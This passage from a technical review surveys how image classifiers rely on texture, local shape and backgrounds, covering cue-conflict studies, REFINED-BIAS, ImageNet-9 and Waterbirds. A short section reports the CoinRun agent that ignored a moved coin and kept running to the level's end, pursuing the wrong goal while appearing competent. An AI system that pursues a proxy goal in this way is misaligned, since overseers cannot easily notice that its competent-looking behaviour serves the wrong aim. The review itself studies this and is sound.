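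Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in ImageNet training. Developers usually train on random crops, each covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph and enlarged to a standard size. If all proportions in that range are equally likely, nearly half the crops show less than half of the photograph. Such a crop often cuts off the object's outline but keeps plenty of its fur or skin. When the team always used the centre of the photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tested.

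Changing the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. The team added one change after another to the training of ResNet-50:

| Training, with changes added in turn | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
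| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher score did not come only from fewer texture answers. The final network also classified sketches more accurately (30.5% compared with 22.4%), but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

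The training objective and the architecture mattered less. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. A network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of the improvement over standard training. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention, which transformers rely on, left shape bias at about 20%, and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system also scored about 20%.

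### Whether texture wins because it is simpler

These results weaken the claim that networks prefer texture because it is simpler. Marty and colleagues estimated complexity from how many examples a network needs, and by that measure the large letters were no more complex than the small ones. Predictivity better explains the effect of cropping. When a crop removes an object's outline from a training image, texture can still predict the label but shape cannot. Some ImageNet classes may add to texture's advantage, since the many dog breeds have similar shapes and a network may need to use their coats to tell them apart.

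The results with letters may not apply to photographs, because the large letters varied only in position and in a rotation of up to 45 degrees, whereas a cat's outline changes with pose and viewpoint. ResNet-50 reached 79.0% top-five accuracy when it was trained and tested on stylised images, compared with 92.9% on ordinary ones. This gap could mean that shape is harder to learn from photographs, although style transfer may also have damaged the shapes. Texture may therefore be the simpler cue in ImageNet, but a bias towards texture is not evidence of this, because random crops would favour texture even if the two cues were equally simple.

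### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that cue-conflict images exaggerated the difference between people and networks. They make three criticisms of the method:

- The texture in these images also carries colour and pieces of local shape, such as contours.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more pixels and is more available to a network.
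- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape because the texture is more conspicuous, yet depend mostly on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and recorded how much accuracy remained.

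To remove global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

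The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

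The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have looked like a texture bias in the cue-conflict experiment.

The shuffling result is hard to explain if ResNet-50 uses only texture. Shuffling leaves the surface patterns inside each piece intact, so a network that collected evidence only from small patches should have stayed fairly accurate. ResNet-50 evidently relied on details that were larger than the pieces or crossed their edges.

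But the 80% and the 28% are not directly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling left only 18% of the shape signal. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. In separate tests on several kinds of image, the researchers also used a stronger blur that left 35% of the texture signal, and found similar patterns. This only partly answers the objection, because that blur also removed a third of the shape signal.

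Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The edges may therefore explain part of the drop to 28% on the 6 by 6 grid, but probably not most of it. The scoring rule had a smaller effect. The team counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, and counting the network's best guess instead raised accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid from 28% to 36%.

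Texture matters more when the classes are finer. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape was still the more important cue for 88% of the classes, with exceptions such as zebra, spider's web and stone wall. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. In such tasks, texture or colour can be part of the core feature, so relying on it is not necessarily a mistake.

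### Problems with the images and the ratio

Kim and colleagues agree that cue-conflict scores are unreliable, but for partly different reasons. They found that many of the images do not show both cues clearly. In one, a keyboard with elephant texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When they asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images, accuracy was 78% for shape and 42% for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

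People's preference for shape could therefore come partly from not recognising the texture. But this cannot explain all of the preference, because someone who named the two cues in proportion to how recognisable they were would have a shape bias of about 65%, below the 95.9% in the original experiment.

Another weakness of the score is that it is a ratio. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises each ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise just because it gets worse at recognising texture.

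In one example, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, then added a new classifier for the ordinary ImageNet labels. The resulting network had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on the labels throughout. Nearly all of the increase came from texture answers, which fell from 48.2% of the images to 29.8%, while shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

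Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the possible answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the experiment considers only a few categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", an experiment that excludes "rabbit" counts the network as recognising a cat. With all the labels available, the convolutional networks the team tested gave an answer matching the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

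### Testing each cue alone

Their replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. Its 6,000 images cover ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry. To make the shape images, the researchers isolated the object, blurred its surface, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

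A network's sensitivity to a cue depends on where the correct label ranks among all of its labels:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label).

The correct label contributes 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Unlike the ratio, this measure allows a network to score well on both cues or badly on both. The results often disagree with cue-conflict scores:

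| Network | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylised images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary images | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 20.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
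| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The standard ResNet-50 was about equally sensitive to shape and texture. The BagNet, which uses only small image patches, had almost no sensitivity to shape, so the benchmark can detect a network that relies only on texture. Adversarial training gave a very high cue-conflict score but lowered sensitivity to both cues. Modern training, which mixes and masks images, made ResNet-50 much more sensitive to shape but barely changed its cue-conflict score. Burgert and colleagues found that modern training similarly raised accuracy on images without local shape from 28% to 62%.

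Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' method for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for still relying on ratios. The first criticism fits the large texture signal that remained after bilateral filtering. The second is less convincing, because Burgert and colleagues report a separate figure for each cue and divide only by accuracy on the original photographs.

The REFINED-BIAS researchers draw their main evidence against Burgert and colleagues' method from 32 versions of ResNet-50. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape, including training on stylised images and on images with distorted texture. REFINED-BIAS showed an increase for all four, while Burgert and colleagues' method showed no significant change for two. However, this test assumes that training designed to promote shape does so, which is one of the things a benchmark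 should be able to check.

When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the increases were no longer statistically significant, so their results may not apply to ordinary objects, which usually combine both cues. Because each image contains only one cue, the benchmark tests whether a network can use shape, but not whether it does so when texture is also present.

### What remains of the original finding

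The behaviour that Geirhos and colleagues reported is real. Three teams have measured a shape bias of about 20% for a standard ResNet-50 on these images, much lower than people's. But the score does not show that the network does not use shape. Its accuracy collapsed when Burgert and colleagues broke up local shape, and it recognised many of the plain contours in REFINED-BIAS.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that standard training produces networks that depend on small details more than people do. ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy than people did on photographs cut into small pieces. Whether those details count as texture or local shape depends partly on how the terms are defined. The evidence on global shape is weaker, because people and networks both did well with the pieces of a 3 by 3 grid, which are large enough to contain whole parts of an object.

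The finding that training data can change the bias also holds up. Adding stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.73, and the sensitivity was still 0.68 after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. But the cue-conflict score returned almost to its starting point, so a network may stay better at recognising shape while again preferring texture when the two conflict.

### Vision-language models

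Some newer networks learn from images paired with text instead of fixed labels. CLIP, for example, learned to match 400 million images to their captions. It came closest to people of the networks that Burgert and colleagues tested, keeping 76% of its accuracy without local shape. They suggest that captions encourage a network to learn concepts rather than surface details. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in three open versions of CLIP.

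Language may not be the cause. The vision transformers DeiT and Swin, neither of which learned from captions, kept 73% and 71% of their accuracy without local shape. DINOv2, a family of models trained on images alone, also preferred shape in Kim and colleagues' tests. CLIP differs from the standard ResNet-50 in architecture, size and amount of training data, any of which could have contributed.

Vision-language models can miss shapes that people see easily. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested several models on scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 21.2% of the shapes and ChatGPT-4o identified 15.2%, even when told to look for them. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures do not describe current systems.

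### A training schedule modelled on infant vision

Lu and colleagues used the scenes to test a new way of training. Newborn babies see blurred images with little contrast or colour, while networks normally see sharp photographs from the start. The researchers combined studies of human vision from birth to the age of 25 into a schedule for altering training images:

- Blur decreases as simulated eyesight improves.
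- Colour increases from none to full strength.
- A contrast filter splits each image into waves and deletes the weakest ones, deleting fewer as the network's simulated age rises.

Three versions of ResNet-50 aged at different speeds as they trained on 1.5 million photographs. Standard training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version that favoured accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%, so in this case a higher shape bias did not reduce accuracy. The version that favoured shape had a shape bias of 90%. A balanced version had a shape bias of 83% and an accuracy about four points below that of standard training. The balanced schedule also raised the shape bias of eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

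The contrast filter had the largest effect, producing a shape bias of 73% on its own, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three changes together. According to Lu and colleagues, the strongest waves in an image carry the overall structure of its objects, while weaker ones carry more of the texture. The filter therefore hides much of the texture during early training.

Networks that saw the same changes in random order made fewer shape-based choices, so the benefit came partly from the order and not only from the wider variety of images. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that networks still relied somewhat on complex features if they had learned them before a simpler one became available.

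These scores share the weaknesses of cue-conflict images, so the hidden shapes are a useful second test. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 8.7% of them, one trained on stylised images recognised 14.3%, and the version of the new schedule that favoured shape recognised 36.2%. The version that favoured accuracy recognised only 16.4%, despite its high shape bias. Lu and colleagues warn that a high cue-conflict score does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape.

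A training schedule that hides fine detail early on may be unsuitable for tasks in which texture is the core feature. Şirin and colleagues found that networks already relied too much on coarse patterns when classifying tissue and fabrics, and such a schedule could make this worse.

### Language guidance

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tried two ways of using a language model to influence a network trained on ordinary labels. Ordinary labels make every pair of classes equally different, whereas a description in words can show that a cat is more like a dog than a truck.

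Explicit guidance first turns a description of each class into a list of numbers, using a language model that does not change during training. For each batch of N images, the method calculates how similar every pair is according to the image network, S_v, and according to the descriptions of their classes, S_l. It then adds a penalty for the difference between these two tables:

loss = classification loss + λ · ‖S_v − S_l‖² / N².

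The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. Implicit guidance passes the image network's output through a fixed block from a language model before the final classifier, without adding a penalty.

Standard networks mostly classified cue-conflict images made from a smaller version of ImageNet by texture, and both methods shifted their answers towards shape. With either method, networks also lost less accuracy as the researchers replaced more of the original texture. Explicit guidance raised accuracy on the unaltered photographs from 58.7% to 65.6%.

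The improvement on Waterbirds was modest. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with explicit guidance and to 20.2% with implicit guidance. The comparison for implicit guidance is also confounded. Gowda and colleagues switched to a version of the Adam optimiser for that method, and Vasudeva and colleagues had found that Adam can improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without any language model.

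### How people choose features

In *Feature blindness* (2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers found that people, like networks, neglect highly predictive features. Comparisons between the two can wrongly suggest that people use all the useful information in an image. Participants in the study sorted artificial objects into five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, whose arrangement gave the object its shape.

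A second feature also indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, it was the position and colour of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. In some experiments only 80% of the training images had an informative shape, so the second feature predicted the category more reliably. The researchers then showed new images in which the two features conflicted or only one was informative.

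People relied on shape and ignored local features, even when those features were clearly visible and more predictive. When shape and overall colour were both informative, some people learned shape and others learned colour, but few learned both. In follow-up experiments, people failed to learn the categories from local features even when shape was uninformative, or when the researchers told them what kind of feature to look for.

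Convolutional networks also tended to rely on one feature, but that feature was often local, and they relied on it more as it became more predictive. Malhotra and colleagues compared people and networks with an ideal learner that had no prior preferences and used all the available information, and found that neither behaved like it.

People's preference for shape may therefore also be a bias. The researchers suggest that people look for features that demand less mental effort and are more likely to work on new objects. If so, people may prefer shape because it is easier for them to use, and their preference is not evidence that shape is a complex feature that only a more capable learner would use.

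The shape bias was also much less stable in networks. When Malhotra and colleagues took a network that had learned to favour shape and trained it on the new objects, it switched to other features. This happened even when they kept its convolutional layers fixed, so the network changed which features it used without learning to detect new ones.

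## Backgrounds and objects

Texture and local shape both belong to the object, so a network that prefers one to the other still uses the object, but a network that relies on the background may not. Neglect here means low reliance on the foreground. A network neglects an object to the extent that its answers would stay the same if a different object replaced it.

A network can use the background without neglecting the object. Suppose that it adds a score for the object to a score for the background. If the object's score is always larger, a misleading background never changes the answer, even if the network could predict many labels from the background alone.

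### Three kinds of measurement

Researchers mostly measure reliance on backgrounds and objects in three ways:

- They remove the object and count how often the network still gives the right label. This is background-only accuracy.
- They paste the object onto a different background and measure the loss of accuracy.
- They add random noise to the object or to the background, and compare the damage.

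Background-only accuracy shows what a network can extract from the scene alone, but not how much it relies on the scene when the object is visible. Swapping the background tests this reliance more directly, but accuracy may also fall because of rough edges or mismatched lighting. Adding noise to a region keeps the object in its own surroundings, but may disturb the network even if it normally makes little use of that region.

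### The shape of the hole

Removing an object from an image can leave information about it behind. If researchers paint every pixel of a bird black, a network could still recognise the bird from its outline. High accuracy on background-only images would then partly reflect use of the object's shape.

Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, measured the effect of such holes. The task was to find photographs of the same jaguar, which people do by comparing the spots on its coat. A network ranks the other photographs by similarity to a given one, and scores 1 if all photographs of the same animal rank above the rest. The researchers measured reliance on the background by dividing the network's score on backgrounds alone by its score on jaguars alone. A ratio of 1 means the network identifies the animal equally well from either.

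One set of background images had a black hole in the shape of the jaguar. In the other set, an image generator filled the hole with vegetation.

| Network | Ratio with the hole | Ratio with the hole filled |
|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2, trained on wildlife | 0.848 | 0.516 |
| EVA-02 | 0.940 | 0.661 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.125 | 0.905 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 1.009 | 1.034 |

Filling the hole lowered the ratio for most of the 102 trained networks. The average fell from 0.501 to 0.396, and the number of networks with a ratio of at least 1 fell from 12 to 3. The outline can reveal the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it, which may be similar in several pictures of the same jaguar, even though the outline doesn't distinguish one jaguar from another. The generator also replaced some real scenery around each jaguar, because it worked on a region slightly larger than the outline, so part of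 the fall may come from losing that scenery.

The hole mattered less for comparing networks, because the two methods ranked all 102 almost identically (correlation 0.964). A larger problem is that the ratio depends on both the background score and the jaguar score. EVA-02 and EfficientNetV2-M scored almost the same on the filled backgrounds (0.200 and 0.206), but their ratios differ because EVA-02 scored 0.303 on jaguars alone and EfficientNetV2-M only 0.199. A high ratio can therefore come from poor use of the animal as well as heavy use of the background.

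### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made the best-known set of images for separating backgrounds from objects. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, so guessing is 11% accurate. They made seven altered versions of the photographs. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other only on the nine broad ones. *Noise or Signal* reports only some of the results for the 1,000-class network.

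| Image | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | – | 71.2% |
| Object on black | – | 84.1% |
| Background with an object-shaped black hole | – | 55.8% |
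| Background with a black rectangle | – | 34.0% |
| Background with the rectangle filled by nearby scenery | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Their main measure is the difference between the second and third rows. Both kinds of image are cut and pasted in the same way, so the difference isolates the effect of a background from the wrong class. The difference was 6 to 14 points for the five networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for the five trained on nine classes.

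The first ResNet-50 lost 14 points when objects were moved to another background from the same class, and only 6 more when the background came from a random class. Without the same-class control, most of the damage from editing would have looked like reliance on the background.

The two ResNet-50 networks were equally accurate on the original photographs, but the one trained on nine classes lost more than twice as much accuracy when backgrounds were random. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore did not require its additional reliance on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. Training on finer classes reduced the effect of a wrong background by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

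Here too, the black holes left by removing the objects revealed information about them. The network trained on nine classes scored 55.8% when the hole had the object's shape and 34.0% when it was a rectangle, although the rectangle also hid more of the scene. Even a rectangle shows the object's size and proportions. A network trained only on objects against black, without natural backgrounds, still scored 23.6% on the images with a black rectangle.

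Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background did this for 52% of the non-insect objects. These are worst-case figures, and a randomly chosen background misleads the network far less often.

### More accurate networks

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less accuracy when an object was shown on the wrong background. As ImageNet accuracy rose, networks also got better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they improved faster on objects with random backgrounds. This suggests that high scores do not come mainly from better use of backgrounds.

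Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, found the same pattern in 32 networks. They covered the object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet photographs and had each network choose one of the 1,000 labels. ResNet-18 labelled 74.3% of the intact photographs correctly and 0.9% of the covered ones. A much larger network, trained on about a billion images, labelled 87.4% and 5.9% correctly. The stronger networks also lost less accuracy when Sehwag and colleagues replaced the background with plain white or an unrelated texture.

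The two trends are compatible, since a better network can extract more from both the object and the background. Background-only accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a network neglects objects. By that measure alone, the network that handled new backgrounds best would look like one of the worst. The comparison does not show what caused the improvement, because the stronger networks often differed in size, design and training data at once.

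### Noise in one region

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), added noise to either the object or the background instead of cutting and pasting. They used ImageNet photographs from ten classes, with every object outlined by hand. They took networks pretrained in many different ways and trained only a new final layer for each. All of the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on images without added noise.

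Let a_fg be a network's accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg its accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

(a_bg − a_fg) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The result is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, and negative if it lowers accuracy less. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average accuracy, which allows fair comparisons between networks that differ in robustness to noise. For example, accuracies of 80% and 60% give a gap of 20 points and a sensitivity of 0.33. Accuracies of 95% and 85% give a gap of only 10 points but a sensitivity of 0.50, because a network with an average of 90% can have a gap of at most 20 points.

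On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, so they did not usually ignore the object completely. But this sensitivity varied widely with the type of training. ResNets trained to withstand adversarial alterations had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below that of standard ResNets. Contrastively trained networks, which learn by matching related images or captions instead of from labels, also tended to score lower than their standard counterparts.

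The result for adversarial training is consistent with ImageNet-9, where it did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong background. Adversarial training also produced a high shape bias on cue-conflict images, so a network can favour shape over texture and still depend heavily on the background.

Transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise increased, while ResNets stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can shift their attention away from a damaged region. Sensitivity also depended on the class of the object, and several networks were often more sensitive to noise around a ship than to noise on the ship itself.

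Equal noise per pixel puts more total noise into the larger region, usually the background. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with equal total noise and found similar results. They also compared saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer, with the outlines of the objects. The average overlap was similar across network types, even though their responses to noise differed greatly. A saliency map that covers an object is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on that object.

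### How the loss grows with distance

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, November 2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, which measures how accuracy changes as backgrounds go from slightly wrong to completely wrong.

The measure of distance comes from the last layer of a classifier. This layer has a list of weights for each class, and it calculates the score for a class by multiplying the network's internal features by those weights and adding the results. Classes with similar weights gain from the same features. For two classes with weights u_i and u_j, the distance is

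1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers standardised the distances from ten networks and averaged them. The distance between an object and a background is then the distance between the object's class and the class of whatever originally stood in that scene. In a scene that once contained a hen, for instance, other birds are close.

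The original objects were removed from 260 ImageNet scenes, the holes were filled, and objects from 918 classes were pasted in, giving 953,862 images. The pasted objects were large, typically about half as wide or half as tall as the picture.

Accuracy declined steadily with distance in all 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. It fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, averaging 14.5. Part of this decline occurred because some of the pasted objects were harder to recognise on any background. When they adjusted for this, and for the object's size and position and the difficulty of each scene, the average fall was 9.9 points.

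They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. With the object on plain black, plain white or noise, accuracy was only 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. Six representative networks correctly labeled 13.3% of the backgrounds alone, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. This is more than twice the highest figure Sehwag and colleagues reported, but the white patches in Sehwag and colleagues' images may have lowered accuracy, and the two teams used different images.

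When networks were given only the background of an image, their wrong answers were often classes similar to the missing object. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one, compared with 3% expected by chance. Some of the others were reasonable descriptions of the picture, because the 1,000 ImageNet labels include places such as "seashore" and "valley".

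On average, accuracy fell steadily with distance, but for 76 of the 260 backgrounds it tended to rise. Natural scenes most often made distant objects harder to recognise, while rooms, roads and other human surroundings more often had the reverse effect. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people expect fewer kinds of object in a natural scene, but they have not tested this explanation.

The decline also depends on how distance is defined. It appeared again, at 8 to 12 points, when the researchers derived distances from three other networks whose features had not been learned from labels. It did not appear with three other measures: the links between words in a dictionary-like database, CLIP's representations of the class names, and the visual similarity of two classes' images. With these measures, average accuracy first fell and then rose.

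This makes sense given what the original measure captures. If two classes have similar weights, background features that support one will also support the other, so a background that is close to the object by this measure helps and a distant one does not. The finding is that networks add evidence from the background to evidence from the object in a predictable way. It does not establish that recognition gets worse as a scene becomes stranger by human standards. The overall fall also does not mean that the networks failed to detect the object, since Bersch and colleagues found signs of it inside vision transformers in some cases where the answer was wrong.

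### Models that have not trained on the task

Large models can label images from a dataset they were not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Such a model has not been trained on the artificial link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, but it may have learned a similar link from photographs on the internet, where waterbirds usually appear near water.

Roder and Schweighofer tested three of these models on Waterbirds. CLIP chose whichever class name best matched the image. SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a user names, chose the class for which it marked the largest area. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model released in 2025, answered a written question. Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, which contains generated pictures of four dog breeds in settings such as desert, snow and jungle. The last column gives the range over six versions of Spawrious.

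| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Dogs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% | 79.6–92.4% |
| SAM3 | 64.1% | 38.0% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5% | 70.6% | 72.8–85.7% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 93.6% | 74.9% | 34.5–89.1% |

None of the three models matched the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, even though the ResNet-50 was trained on images with misleading backgrounds. Qwen3-VL came closest, but its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background, and its score dropped considerably without it. A model that can follow such an instruction has an advantage when the user already knows which cue is misleading.

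CLIP did much better on the dogs. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many pictures of dogs in its training data and to the lack of a strong link between breeds and settings. The class names may also have contributed to its low score of 31.5% on the birds. An image of a sparrow in front of a lake shows a bird and water, so it could match the word "waterbird" even if CLIP has recognised the sparrow. The score is therefore not a clean measure of how much CLIP neglects the bird.

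CounterAnimal avoids both the pasted objects and the unusual class names. It groups photographs of each kind of animal by whether the background is common or rare for that animal. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports that CLIP performs significantly worse on the rare backgrounds. So training on a very large and varied set of images does not by itself remove the reliance on typical surroundings. It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest multimodal models of late 2026, since both CLIP and Qwen3-VL are older.

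### An agent that ignored the coin

Agents can also neglect an object that matters to their task. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the end.

Going to the end and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the data favoured the coin. This resembles Waterbirds without the birds on mismatched backgrounds, with location in place of the background. The agent's errors were harder to notice than a wrong label because it still played skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal.

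### When the background is evidence

An object's surroundings carry information about what it is. A blurred white rectangle on a desk in front of a screen is probably a keyboard, and a person would use the desk to recognise it. Much of the research is therefore too strict in treating any use of the background as an error.

Probability can separate justified from excessive use of the background. In the Waterbirds task of Hermann and colleagues, a clear view of the bird gives odds of 99 to 1 and the background gives odds of 19 to 1, so the best classifier follows the bird when the two conflict. Suppose a bird in front of water is so blurred that its appearance favours "landbird" by only 3 to 1. If both kinds of bird are equally common and the two cues err independently, the combined odds of a landbird are 3 to 19. The best answer is then "waterbird", with a probability of 86%.

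A network that relies on the water to classify the bird in the blurred picture is using the background correctly, even if the bird turns out to be a landbird, but a network that does so in the clear picture is giving the background more weight than the statistics justify. Wrong answers of both kinds lower an accuracy score equally.

The calculation changes for the balanced Waterbirds test set, where the background is not evidence of the bird's type. The best answer for the blurred bird is then "landbird", with a probability of 75%. A network cannot learn from the training images that the background will be uninformative in the test. Its loss of accuracy on such a test therefore reflects both excessive use of the background and use that was reasonable in training but no longer helps.

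To tell whether a network relies on the background more than the evidence justifies, we need an estimate of what the best classifier would do with the same evidence. Hermann and colleagues made this estimate for Waterbirds and found that their networks followed the background much more often than the best classifier would. ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k have no such baseline. The objects in ImageNet-OOC1k are large, so a good classifier should seldom need the background, but the networks may have been less certain about a cut-out object than a person would be. The training statistics could therefore justify some of the fall of 9 to 19 points.

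Backgrounds help networks classify ordinary photographs much more often than they mislead them. Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on the smaller version of their nine-class dataset. For about 35% of the test photographs, it labelled the original correctly but mislabelled the same object on a random background. In only about 3%, the clearest cases of harm, it labelled the object correctly on a random background but mislabelled both the original photograph and its background alone.

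The 35% probably overestimates how often the network needs the background. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on backgrounds from the same class and 53.6% on random ones. More than a third of the total loss occurred with backgrounds that still matched the class, and much of that portion may be due to damage from the editing. Even so, a network that ignored every background would probably have been less accurate on these photographs.

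Janouskova and colleagues argue against treating all such correlations as spurious. They cite a study of part of ImageNet in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained on objects got wrong. They also accept that context can mislead. For example, a network could mistake a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa for a snow leopard. Their method, RCOR, combines a prediction based on the object with one based on the whole image.

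In *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether networks can both ignore a misleading background and use a helpful one. They pasted ten kinds of object onto ten plain colours or ten kinds of scene, and paired each kind of object with one background in most training images. One test showed clear objects on mismatched backgrounds. The other kept the usual backgrounds but damaged the objects with blur, fog, snow and other effects.

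Across 170 networks for each type of background, those that did better on mismatched backgrounds tended to do worse on damaged objects. The correlation was −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes. Several training methods intended to make networks ignore misleading features improved accuracy on the mismatched backgrounds but significantly reduced it on the damaged objects, so a researcher who tested only mismatched backgrounds would have seen only the improvement.

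The trade-off is not inevitable. In the calculation with the birds, the same rule relies on the bird when it is clear and on the water when the bird is blurred, because a blurred bird provides less evidence. Ying and colleagues likewise propose that a network should give most weight to the object and a little to the background, so that the background decides the answer only when the object is ambiguous. Their test of damaged objects, however, rewards heavy use of the background, because the usual background was always present. In real photographs, an object can be both hard to see and in an unusual place, so even the best use of context will sometimes give the wrong answer.

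## Object information that is learned but not used

A network that relies little on an object may never have learned to represent it, or may represent it but give it too little weight in the answer. Errors on mismatched backgrounds look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the network's internal activity to tell them apart.

### What a linear probe measures

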